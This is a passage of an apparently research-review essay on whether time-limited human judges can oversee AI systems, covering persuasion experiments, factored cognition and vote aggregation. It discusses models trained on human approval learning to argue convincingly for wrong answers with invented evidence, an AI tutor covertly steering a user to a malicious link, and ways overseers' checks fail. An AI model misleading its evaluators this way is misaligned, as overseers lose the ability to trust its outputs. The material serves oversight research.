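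It isn't obvious whether a short time limit makes manipulation easier or harder. The case that it makes manipulation easier can be called the scrutiny argument:

1. A judge needs time to check a claim, because she has to think of what would make it false and then look for it.
2. She needs only seconds to sense whether the claim sounds plausible.
3. An AI system can make a false claim sound plausible more easily than it can make the claim survive a check.
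4. A shorter limit therefore removes the check but leaves the impression, so more plausible falsehoods get through.

The case that a short limit protects the judge can be called the exposure argument:

1. An AI system can influence a judge only through what she reads or hears.
2. A longer encounter usually contains more material, and a conversation also lets the system adapt to her replies.
3. Her resistance doesn't grow as fast as the material does. She may tire, lose track of earlier points or reason her way to a strange conclusion.
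4. A brief encounter therefore moves her less.

Both arguments could be right, because one is about how much time a judge has and the other is about how much material she sees. A judge might be hardest to manipulate when she has an hour to check one short answer, and easiest to manipulate when she reads an hour of messages with no pause to check any of them. The scrutiny argument fails if judges can't expose false claims however long they have, and the exposure argument fails if most of the influence happens in the first minute. Showing a judge less can also backfire if the AI system spreads a flaw over many steps that each look sound.

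### False headlines

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) asked 760 Americans to judge whether news headlines were true. Each person saw 16 true and 16 false headlines, half favouring Republicans and half favouring Democrats. About half the participants had six seconds per headline and lost their bonus for any late answer. The rest had no time limit.

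People who judged headlines without a time limit were right 72.7% of the time, compared with 69.6% for people with one. Estimated d′, which measures how well people distinguished true headlines from false ones, fell from 1.44 to 1.17 under the limit. Response bias hardly changed, and both groups leaned towards calling headlines false. Hurried people therefore accepted more false headlines, as the scrutiny argument predicts, but they also rejected more true ones. A developer can't restore this lost ability to discriminate by adjusting the verdicts afterwards.

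The drop of three percentage points is small, but so was the difference in time. In a pilot study without a limit, people typically took 6.9 seconds per headline, so the six-second limit probably shortened most judgments by only a second or two. A headline also gives readers little to check. The experiment is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size for a rater who gets five minutes instead of an hour.

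Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, restricted people's thinking more severely, using the two-response method from research on reasoning puzzles. About 600 people answered twice for each headline. For the first answer, they had seven seconds and had to remember a pattern of five dots. Another 400 or so people answered only once, without a limit.

After deliberating, people believed fewer of the false headlines but about as many of the true ones. The researchers also tested a theory that people use reasoning to defend their political side. If so, extra thought should have pushed Democrats and Republicans further apart, but it didn't. People were more willing to believe headlines that suited their politics, and this preference was about as strong in their quick answers as in their slow ones.

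The two studies found different effects of hurry on overall credulity. Bago and colleagues' participants became more sceptical after deliberating, while the time limit in Sultan and colleagues' experiment did not change response bias. The memory task may explain the difference, because only Bago and colleagues used one. A rater who is keeping track of instructions, a long answer and a chat window may therefore be more credulous than one who only has a short deadline.

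Giving a quick answer first can also make a person's slower answer less accurate. On headlines that went against their politics, people who had already given a hurried verdict were less accurate in their final verdict than people who had answered only once. Bago and colleagues found the same kind of anchoring on politically neutral headlines. A developer who wants the most accurate slow verdict should therefore be wary of asking the same rater for a quick one first.

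Extra thought also helps less when people don't know enough to tell whether a claim is true. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) had Americans read paragraph-length arguments for and against the view that humans are warming the planet. Some had 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a dot pattern, while others had no restrictions. Those who were free to deliberate judged the arguments more in line with what they already believed about the climate. Once the researchers accounted for those beliefs, deliberation didn't make people more partisan.

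This can be reasonable, since an argument that contradicts everything a person knows may well come from an unreliable source. It also means deliberation protects a judge only as well as her existing beliefs do. If an AI system has already convinced her of something false, more thought could make her more certain that the next falsehood fits what she believes.

### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

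The psychologist Daniel Gilbert offered a reason why hurry might make people credulous and not just inaccurate. Following the philosopher Spinoza, he argued that people believe a statement in the act of understanding it and need a further step to reject it, so if something interrupts that step, they keep believing it.

Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested this in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (1990). They showed people definitions of unfamiliar words, such as "a monishna is a star", and revealed after each one whether it was true or false. Sometimes a tone then sounded, and participants had to press a button. The interruptions made people more likely to remember false definitions as true, but not to remember true ones as false.

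In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone had people read crime reports and recommend prison sentences. The participants knew that statements in red were false. When the false statements made the crime sound worse, readers who could concentrate recommended about seven years, while readers who also had to watch for certain digits on the screen recommended about eleven. When the false statements made the crime sound less serious, both groups recommended about six. A further experiment used time pressure instead of distraction, and false information again influenced people's judgments.

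Later experiments narrowed the claim. *Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) found that interruption did not have this effect when people learned something useful from a statement being false. *Plausibility Matters* (Vorms, Harris and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the unfamiliar words but varied how plausible the statements were, and found that interrupted people tended to treat implausible statements as false rather than true. *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) used the crime reports again and found that false statements influenced people even when nothing distracted them.

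It therefore seems unlikely that people automatically believe everything they understand. But the bias still appears with plausible statements, which a model trained on human approval would tend to produce. Gilbert's readers also had help that an overseer lacks, because the false statements they read were printed in red.

### How much does a longer conversation add?

If the exposure argument is right, a long conversation should shift people's views more than a single message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this as part of three experiments with 76,977 British adults. AI models tried to persuade people on political issues, and the researchers measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. Most people talked with a model, for nine minutes on average, but some only read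 a 200-word message.

Conversation was 41% (2.9 points) more persuasive than a message with GPT-4o and 52% (3.6 points) more persuasive with GPT-4.5. This implies that the message alone moved people by about seven points and the conversation by about ten. The message, which most adults can read in about a minute, therefore had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation. Limiting a judge to a single message would reduce an AI system's influence, but most of it would remain.

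A smaller experiment found no persuasive advantage in conversation. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), 200 Hebrew speakers answered five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. They then either discussed the questions on Telegram or read one paragraph about each, and answered again. People who talked with an AI changed 19.2% of their answers, and people who read its paragraphs changed 18.4%. When the partner or writer was human, the figures were 23.6% and 21.2%. None of these differences was significant.

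With only 50 people in each condition and yes-or-no answers, the experiment could easily have missed an effect the size of the one in the British study. The AI shortened its messages to match each user's style, so its conversations may not have contained many more facts than its paragraphs. No group answered twice without any persuasion, so some of the changed answers may have been ordinary wavering.

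When persuasion happens within a conversation also matters. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people to state their belief after every message from an AI model, usually in conversations of four turns. They grouped 84 people by how their beliefs moved: 44 hardly changed their minds, while the other 40 shifted a lot early on and then moved partway back.

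If that pattern holds for overseers, stopping a conversation early could catch a judge when the AI has persuaded her most, which is the opposite of what the exposure argument implies. But the evidence is thin. The sample is small, and asking people for a number after each message may have made them think about it more than they otherwise would.

### Less material or more time to think?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) mainly compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters who had researched the issues in advance. The AI models were more persuasive. To find out why, the researchers ran a version in which the AI had to write messages about as short as the debaters' and send them about as slowly.

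| | Normal AI | Constrained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 |
| Delay before each message | under 1 second | 92 seconds |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 |
| Shift in opinion compared with a control group | about 14 points | about 10 points |

The limits removed the AI's advantage over the debaters, who had by then practised against it. Under the limits, the AI made a third as many claims but kept about 70% of its effect, so the first dozen claims evidently had more effect than the next two dozen.

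Both arguments can explain this result. People saw less material, so the AI had less to influence them with. They also had a minute and a half between messages to think of objections. By comparison, the median conversation in the first of the researchers' experiments lasted 14 minutes, and 37 claims in that time would come to one every 23 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to argue back.

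They also mention evidence against that explanation. Opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, so if the explanation were right, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. At a follow-up five to ten months later, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. Most of the effect had faded in both cases, which suggests that a judge's verdict right after a conversation may differ from the one she would give months later.

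An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the length of the AI's messages and the rater's time independently. In the meantime, limiting how much an AI system may write seems a better precaution than limiting how long the rater may think, because shorter messages reduce the rater's exposure to the AI's text without reducing scrutiny. A shorter deadline for the same text only reduces scrutiny.

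### Was it the truth that persuaded them?

A person who changes her mind because she has learned relevant facts hasn't been manipulated. If longer conversations change judges' minds this way, they would help judges, as the designers of debate hope. The most persuasive prompt in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments indeed told models to provide facts and evidence. It beat prompts to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values.

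But more factual claims also meant more false ones. In one experiment, prompting GPT-4o to provide facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The researchers also estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one, along with roughly three times as many true ones.

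The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making many claims quickly, not the reason people changed their minds. Telling one model to use invented information did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, the number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

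In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. They also asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers barely correlated (0.05) with how much of what the partner said was false. People who heard inaccurate claims were as likely to feel they had learned a lot as people who heard accurate ones.

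Although most of the claims were true, people appear to have responded to how many there were, not to whether they were true. That is a serious weakness in a judge, but an overseer may not share it. These participants were discussing political opinions, which have no answer key, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. The next experiment asked people to look for errors and paid them more for finding the right answer.

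### Wrong answers from a model trained to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They trained one small language model to answer reading questions from *QuALITY* and another to write short programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

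Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each reading question. They saw the story, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run the code on their own tests. The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a reward model based on judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

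| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer. After training, it argued consistently and backed wrong answers with convincing evidence that it had invented or taken out of context. The programming model wrote code that people found hard to follow, so they relied on a few simple tests, which the code passed. In one example, a program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

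Laziness doesn't explain the results. People used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540).

Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so their experiment doesn't show that haste caused the mistakes. More time would probably have helped with the reading questions, because most people need far longer than three minutes to read one of the stories, and someone who had read it could recognise an invented quotation. Pang and colleagues' unhurried readers did far better than their hurried ones, but neither group had a model arguing for the wrong answer, so the result doesn't show how much extra time helps judges who do face one.

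Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more basic objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. The model in training received only the beginning of each story, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It could therefore earn more reward by becoming more convincing, but had little chance to earn it by becoming more accurate.

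Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three set-ups, the reading task with general preferences. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They also switched to a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and had it give its reasoning before its answer. The share of correct answers rose to over 70% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed around 50%. The simulated result reversed once the model had what it needed to answer correctly.

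In a rerun that kept the newer model and the new instructions but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The original finding may therefore have depended on the model or the wording of the instructions as well as the missing text.

They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They also didn't retrain the programming model, although they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. They thought the length limit might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They accept that optimising for human approval can create incentives to mislead people, and dispute only whether this experiment shows it happening under ordinary training.

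The original researchers replied that they had deliberately used flawed reward models. They had withheld the story to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document, as earlier experiments on oversight had done. They also said many developers cut long texts to save computing power. They still regarded the deception as unintended because they had never instructed the model to deceive or directly rewarded it for deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper didn't mention these choices.

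The reply is partly convincing. A rater with three minutes and a long story resembles a judge who hasn't read it, and training on her verdicts would reward some arguments only for sounding right. But she has seen part of the story and can search it for a quotation, so her approval still depends partly on the truth, which the reward models' approval did not. Wen and colleagues' human results remain good evidence that a few minutes of checking offers little protection against a model that has learned to sound right, but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary feedback training produces such a model.

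### The appearance of effort

An AI system can also win approval by seeming to have thought hard. De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, gave people short descriptions of someone who solved complex problems either by following intuition and spending little time, or by reflecting deeply and spending a lot. The descriptions also presented the person's past accuracy as high or low, or left it unspecified.

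Participants rated slow thinkers as better reasoners, smarter and more worth listening to, even when fast thinkers were just as accurate. The preference remained when participants had only a few seconds to respond or had to remember a visual pattern at the same time. Hurried raters are therefore also likely to favor answers that seem carefully considered, and they have less time to check whether those answers are good.

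Real users of AI models show a related preference. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Each answer usually appears gradually as the model writes it. To save money, the site sometimes reused a stored answer from the same model to the same question. Stored answers typically took 0.3 seconds to appear in full.

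The researchers found 265 stored texts that had received votes both when they appeared gradually and when they appeared almost at once. Excluding ties, these texts won 57% of their votes in the gradual form and 29% in the instant form. Visitors also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often, although the words were identical. In a comparison of answers to the same question, where the site chose at random whether to reuse an old answer, the instant answers were 25.8 percentage points less likely to win.

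Visitors may have thought that less work had gone into the instant answers. Chen and colleagues note that text may also be easier to follow when it appears at a readable pace, while people may skim a block that appears all at once. Among answers that appeared gradually, those that took longer than usual for their length won no more often than the others.

A pause before an answer starts may make the answer seem more thoughtful. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which people waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot's reply to begin. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful than those who waited longer, but ratings were no higher after 20 seconds than after 9.

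Developers can remove these cues by showing raters every answer in the same way and at the same speed, but signs of effort within the text, such as a long account of the steps the model took, are harder to remove. For example, a rater with five minutes may have time to open two of the twelve sources a model reportedly checked. If three of the twelve don't support the answer and she picks two at random, she has a 45% chance of finding at least one of those three.

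## Can many short judgments replace one long one?

If one rater has time to open two of an answer's twelve sources, six raters can open all twelve between them. Each can report whether her two sources support the answer, and a seventh can read the reports and give a verdict. This works because each rater can check her sources without knowing what the others found. Splitting a novel among six readers would probably work less well for judging whether its ending makes sense, because whoever reads the ending needs to know what came before it.

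### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the general idea as splitting demanding reasoning into many small tasks that hardly depend on one another. To test the idea, one has to say how small the tasks are and how good the result must be. A demanding version holds that, for most questions a capable person could answer with days or weeks to think, a group can do at least as well under these conditions:

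- Each person works for only a few minutes.
- She sees only her own question, a limited amount of text and the answers to any subquestions she asks.
- The group works out how to split the question under the same limits, because anyone who has already solved a problem can easily break it into steps for others.

Each task also has to make sense by itself. In most workplaces, people who divide up a project still know what the project is, but in factored cognition, someone might check a calculation without knowing that it belongs to a physics problem.

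Slowness would not refute the hypothesis, because its supporters already expect trees of people to be inefficient and plan to train AI models to do the work instead of paying people every time. It would be more damaging if practised groups stopped improving as they added people, while one person with plenty of time still did better. Factored cognition would be much less useful for oversight if this happened when people looked for signs of deception, but developers could still use it to check software if it happened only with questions about poetry.

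In an easier version of the hypothesis, someone who understands the whole question writes out an argument, and people with little time only check its steps. Debate relies on something similar, with AI systems supplying the arguments.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested the easier version by asking people to judge claims about film reviews they had not read. An expert read a Roger Ebert review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, but in either case supported it with subclaims, each backed by short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations to undermine each step.

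Judges saw one step at a time. Some saw a subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and rated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims, and rated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed. Arguments averaged about four steps, and each step received seven or eight judgments.

For comparison, other judges saw the main claim with quotations but no subclaims, or the claim alone. The researchers collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments. (The first two rows of the table include two further arguments.)

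| What the argument contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Ten of the 11 claims accepted at depth 2 were true. That is useful when accepting a false claim does more harm than rejecting a true one, the situation Ought had in mind. But the procedure also rejected more than half of the true claims, and someone who rejected every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Depth 2 accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than depth 1, too small a difference to show that deeper arguments help.

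The accuracy figures are also optimistic, because the researchers chose how to combine the judges' ratings after seeing the data. At depth 2, they took almost the lowest rating for each step and required it to exceed 23%, so one very doubtful judge could be enough to reject an argument. This strictness helped because judges tended to believe what they read. Their average rating was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert thought the claim was false. Three other ways of combining the same ratings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%.

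One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". Anyone who had read the review would know that the critic was insulting immature adults, one of whom is a college graduate, but the judges saw only the quotations. A rebuttal could contain only 200 characters, and the clues to the activists' ages were scattered through a review that could be 5,000 characters long.

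The example also helps explain the two most common problems Ought found when it examined nine false claims that had passed under one of the less strict settings. In eight of the nine, judges overlooked missing evidence. Neither quotation about the activists mentions a school, but judges have to notice that themselves, because no quotation can show what the review leaves out. In eight of the nine, individual steps were also still complicated. To judge the activists' ages, for example, a judge has to recognise sarcasm, decide whether "kids" is literal and weigh the rebuttal.

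Another false claim was that the critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims showed that the critic emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the politics was the reason for the excitement. In fact, the critic admired the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap even though they could see the main claim and all the subclaims.

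True claims often failed because the evidence for them was indirect. A critic might describe a character's miserable day so sympathetically that the paragraph as a whole is favorable to the film, although no single sentence is. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 rejections of true claims in the same setting. Better quality control could prevent many of those mistakes, but indirect evidence still wouldn't fit into a few short quotations.

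The experiment limited what judges could see much more than how long they could think, so it is evidence about context limits. A judge given an hour with the activists' quotations still could not have learned about the college graduate. The experts also wrote claims they thought would suit arguments of this depth, so the method may do worse on claims someone else chose.

### Passing a problem to the next person

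Ought had limited participants' time directly in earlier experiments. In one, called Relay, people worked on puzzles that required both mathematics and programming, such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of positive whole numbers. Each person had ten minutes, then passed notes and code to the next. By the time of Ought's first account of the results, 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, and they had solved four of the puzzles.

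This result is less bad than it sounds, because the attempts came to about 70 minutes per puzzle, and a participant working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Many puzzles therefore received little more time than one person might have needed, and each newcomer spent part of it catching up. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending a whole turn reading. Turns went better when the notes described a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which someone could do without understanding the whole puzzle.

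Mistakes also persisted from one person to the next. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on a puzzle whose code contained a one-line error, and nobody corrected it. Adding people didn't help when none of them had enough time to understand the program.

The organisers concluded that inexperienced people working in relay were probably less efficient than one person working alone. They didn't think they had learned much about whether factored cognition can work. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone, so their failures are weak evidence about the effect of splitting the work. Participants also needed several turns to learn to make the next person's work easier instead of trying to get as far as possible themselves.

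Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions in which seven to ten people tried to answer questions by splitting them into subquestions. The questions were usually reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and participants generally had 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. The organisers were still confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and more total time.

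They also came to doubt the 90-second limit, because it made people frantic and may have made the questions harder than necessary. They became more optimistic about limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. A developer who wants small, self-contained judgments can limit the text in this way and give raters as long as they need for each one.

### When does splitting an estimate help?

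Research on numerical estimates tests splitting a judgment without handing work from one person to another, because the same person answers all the parts. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 students to estimate quantities such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half estimated the quantity directly. The others estimated components such as the population, the share of people who smoked and how much each smoker used, and the researchers combined the numbers.

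For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the estimates built from parts. Splitting the question into parts made little difference to estimates of the number of American families, which students could already judge well.

MacGregor and Armstrong's *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994) found that splitting can also make estimates much worse. They had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or in parts. The table shows the average factor by which people were too high or too low for six of the quantities, where 1 is perfect.

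| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate in parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| US bank failures in one year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, though not always significantly. It worsened them for three of the four smaller quantities. People have little sense of the size of a number like 24 million, but they may know roughly how many drivers there are and how often a driver has an accident.

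According to MacGregor and Armstrong, splitting works best when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. For example, if two parts are each overestimated by 20% and then multiplied, the result is 44% too high. In the question about Argentine immigrants, the parts were no easier than the whole. People disagreed about each part as much as they disagreed about the total.

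Who does the splitting may also matter. Armstrong and colleagues wrote the subquestions themselves, without knowing the answers. In a side test, 11 students who had to split two problems on their own did worse than 11 who received the subquestions. The difference wasn't significant, but it is a reason for caution about factored cognition, which requires people to find good subquestions as well as answer them.

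### Summarising a book in pieces

Splitting a task can make human checking much quicker when an AI model does most of the steps. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise whole books. A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People didn't have to read the book to train the model. They wrote example summaries for individual steps and compared the model's attempts.

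A person took over 12 hours on average to read a full book and more than another hour to summarise it. A single step took less than a fiftieth of that time, so the same number of working hours produced many more judgments to train on.

However, people would not have saved time by doing the whole job in pieces. Reading and summarizing one passage took about six and a half minutes, so the 200 passages would have taken about 22 hours, compared with the roughly 13 hours one person needed for the whole book. The process saved time because the model did most of the steps while people worked on a sample of them.

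Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular new books and rate the model's summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, as some human summaries did, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than people's. Summaries of full books scored lower than summaries at any single step because errors from lower levels built up.

The people who rated single steps could not catch such errors because they compared each summary only with its source text, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries. A faithful summary of a mistaken summary could therefore earn a good rating. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The model reported a marriage proposal, although the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. Wu and colleagues suggest that raters could consult the original text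 when a summary looks confusing, but this error would not look confusing because a marriage proposal is plausible in a Jane Austen novel.

### When an AI model does the splitting

In a more recent experiment, an AI model chose the subquestions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini break each question into about nine parts and answer them. If the model was less than 80% confident about a part, a person without specialist training answered it. The model then combined all the answers. The researchers tested this on 122 questions about which the model had been especially unsure.

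| Type of question | People working alone | Split between the model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that need several web searches | 45% | 55% |
| Reading questions about long stories | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Extremely hard academic questions | 0% | 18% |
| Logic and language puzzles | 28% | 26% |
| Expert-level science | 50% | 8% |
| Whether an AI assistant is behaving suspiciously | 17–100%, depending on the dataset | 0% |

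These percentages come from majority votes, and some are based on a dozen questions or fewer. The rise from 0% to 18%, for example, is a difference of two questions. Across all 122 questions, individuals answered correctly about 28% of the time when they worked alone and about 26% of the time with the split questions, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The results for each type of question are more informative than the average. Splitting helped with questions such as which politician joined a council in the same year as two other events, because people could look up each fact separately. The gain on the reading questions is little evidence about human judgment, because the model passed only 0.5% of the parts to a person and did no better than it had alone.

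On the questions about suspicious behaviour, GPT-5-mini split up the topics of the conversation rather than the assistant's behaviour. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The model wrote ten questions about topics such as weeds and cat deterrents, so nobody had to consider whether the tutor was suspicious. Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to ask about the assistant's behaviour. That could solve this problem, but an overseer who sees only her own part can't tell whether another part is missing.

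The science questions exposed a different weakness. Many required people to combine several kinds of expert evidence at once, such as the symmetry of a molecule and the results of a laboratory test. The model sometimes answered every part with high confidence, passed none to a person and still reached the wrong conclusion. (The right answer to every science question also happened to be listed first, which may have inflated the score of people working alone.)

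Even a good split may leave someone with a hard judgment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about this, and a mistake could undermine every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper calls it an open question whether this is true of AI safety research.

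### Understanding that notes can't carry

The main objection to factored cognition is that some understanding has to build up in one person's mind. A student halfway through a mathematics textbook can solve the next exercise partly because she has already solved a hundred easier ones. She couldn't write down everything she learned from them, and a stranger couldn't absorb it in ten minutes if she did. Even if a tree divides every other task perfectly, the person at the top still has to put the answers together in her own head.

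Wu and colleagues describe a similar problem with novels. An author may show love or resentment growing through details that are each too minor to appear in a chapter summary, so the summaries miss a theme that a reader notices. The same could happen if an AI agent handled a company's purchasing and slightly favoured one supplier every day. Thirty overseers who each reviewed one day might find nothing odd, while one person who read the whole month could see the pattern.

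Supporters of factored cognition reply that a large enough tree could replace intuition with explicit steps. For example, it could work out what a sentence means from every combination of its phrases, without relying on anyone's feeling for the language. In principle, such a tree could carry out any computation, and Ought built a small question-answering system to confirm this. But people who each see a small piece of the problem may never find the right steps, even if the tree could carry them out. Trees of this size would also need AI models in place of people. The film-review experiment provides little evidence that larger trees do better, though Ought hoped that arguments five levels deep would eventually work for whole collections of books.

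Another reply is that AI systems could help inside each step. An assistant could answer an overseer's questions about the material she hasn't read, or search thousands of ways to split an argument for one that people can follow. In the purchasing example, it could add up each supplier's orders and show her the totals. People who split work for each other can't search so widely, so their failures don't prove that an AI system would fail. However, the overseer would depend on the assistant to notice what matters, and if it is similar to the system she is checking, it may miss the same things.

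Supporters also argue that small experiments with people are a poor test. They don't expect a few dozen volunteers to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they haven't read, at least without much larger trees or automation. Ought called its early experiments exploratory and thought they probably hadn't reached "the hard core of factored cognition". This is a fair reason not to reject the hypothesis yet, but it also means the experiments give a developer little reason to rely on it. Nobody has shown that people with a few minutes each can match one person with days on questions where understanding has to build up.

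The objection is stronger the less time each person gets. Someone with a day can learn the background, try several approaches and pass on a conclusion, while someone with 90 seconds can add very little to the notes she received. The objection therefore applies much less to Christiano's early sketch of HCH, which allowed a few days per question, than to a tree of short-horizon overseers. For the same reason, if a group succeeded with a day per person, that would be weak evidence that a group with five minutes per person could too.

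## How do the errors of short judgments combine?

Suppose an AI system supports an answer with a ten-step argument, and a developer accepts the answer only if judges approve every step, as Ought did with claims about film reviews. A different judge checks each step and approves a sound step 90% of the time. A completely sound argument then passes 0.9^10 of the time, or 35%, so the developer rejects about two in three good answers.

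Having five judges vote on each step largely solves this problem. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority approves a sound step more than 99% of the time, and a sound argument passes 92% of the time.

Suppose one of the ten steps is flawed. If each judge spots the flaw 70% of the time, a majority of five spots it 84% of the time. But if haste or clever wording cuts each judge's chance to 40%, the majority spots it only 32% of the time. Adding more judges raises the first majority figure and lowers the second.

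| Judges voting on the flawed step | Flaw spotted if each judge's chance is 70% | Flaw spotted if each judge's chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

The effect on the whole argument is even larger. A lone judge who wrongly objects to a sound step sometimes stops a flawed argument by accident, and voting prevents most of these accidental stops. When each judge has a 40% chance of spotting the flaw, the flawed argument passes 23% of the time with one judge per step and 63% of the time with five judges voting on each step. Even when each judge has a 70% chance, voting raises the pass rate from 12% to 15%.

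A developer can recover some of the loss with a stricter voting rule, such as rejecting a step when at least two of five judges object. If each judge has a 40% chance of spotting the flaw, the five together catch it 66% of the time, and sound arguments pass 43% of the time. Both rates are better than a single judge's. The rule works because judges object to the flawed step 40% of the time and to a sound one only 10% of the time. If the flawed step is so well written that they object to it only 10% of the time too, no voting rule can help.

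### The jury theorem

The mathematics of majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives its two conditions:

- Each voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half.
- The voters are independent, so learning that one of them is right doesn't change the chance that another is.

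For an odd number of voters n, the chance that the majority is right is then

P(majority right) = the sum, over every k above n/2, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

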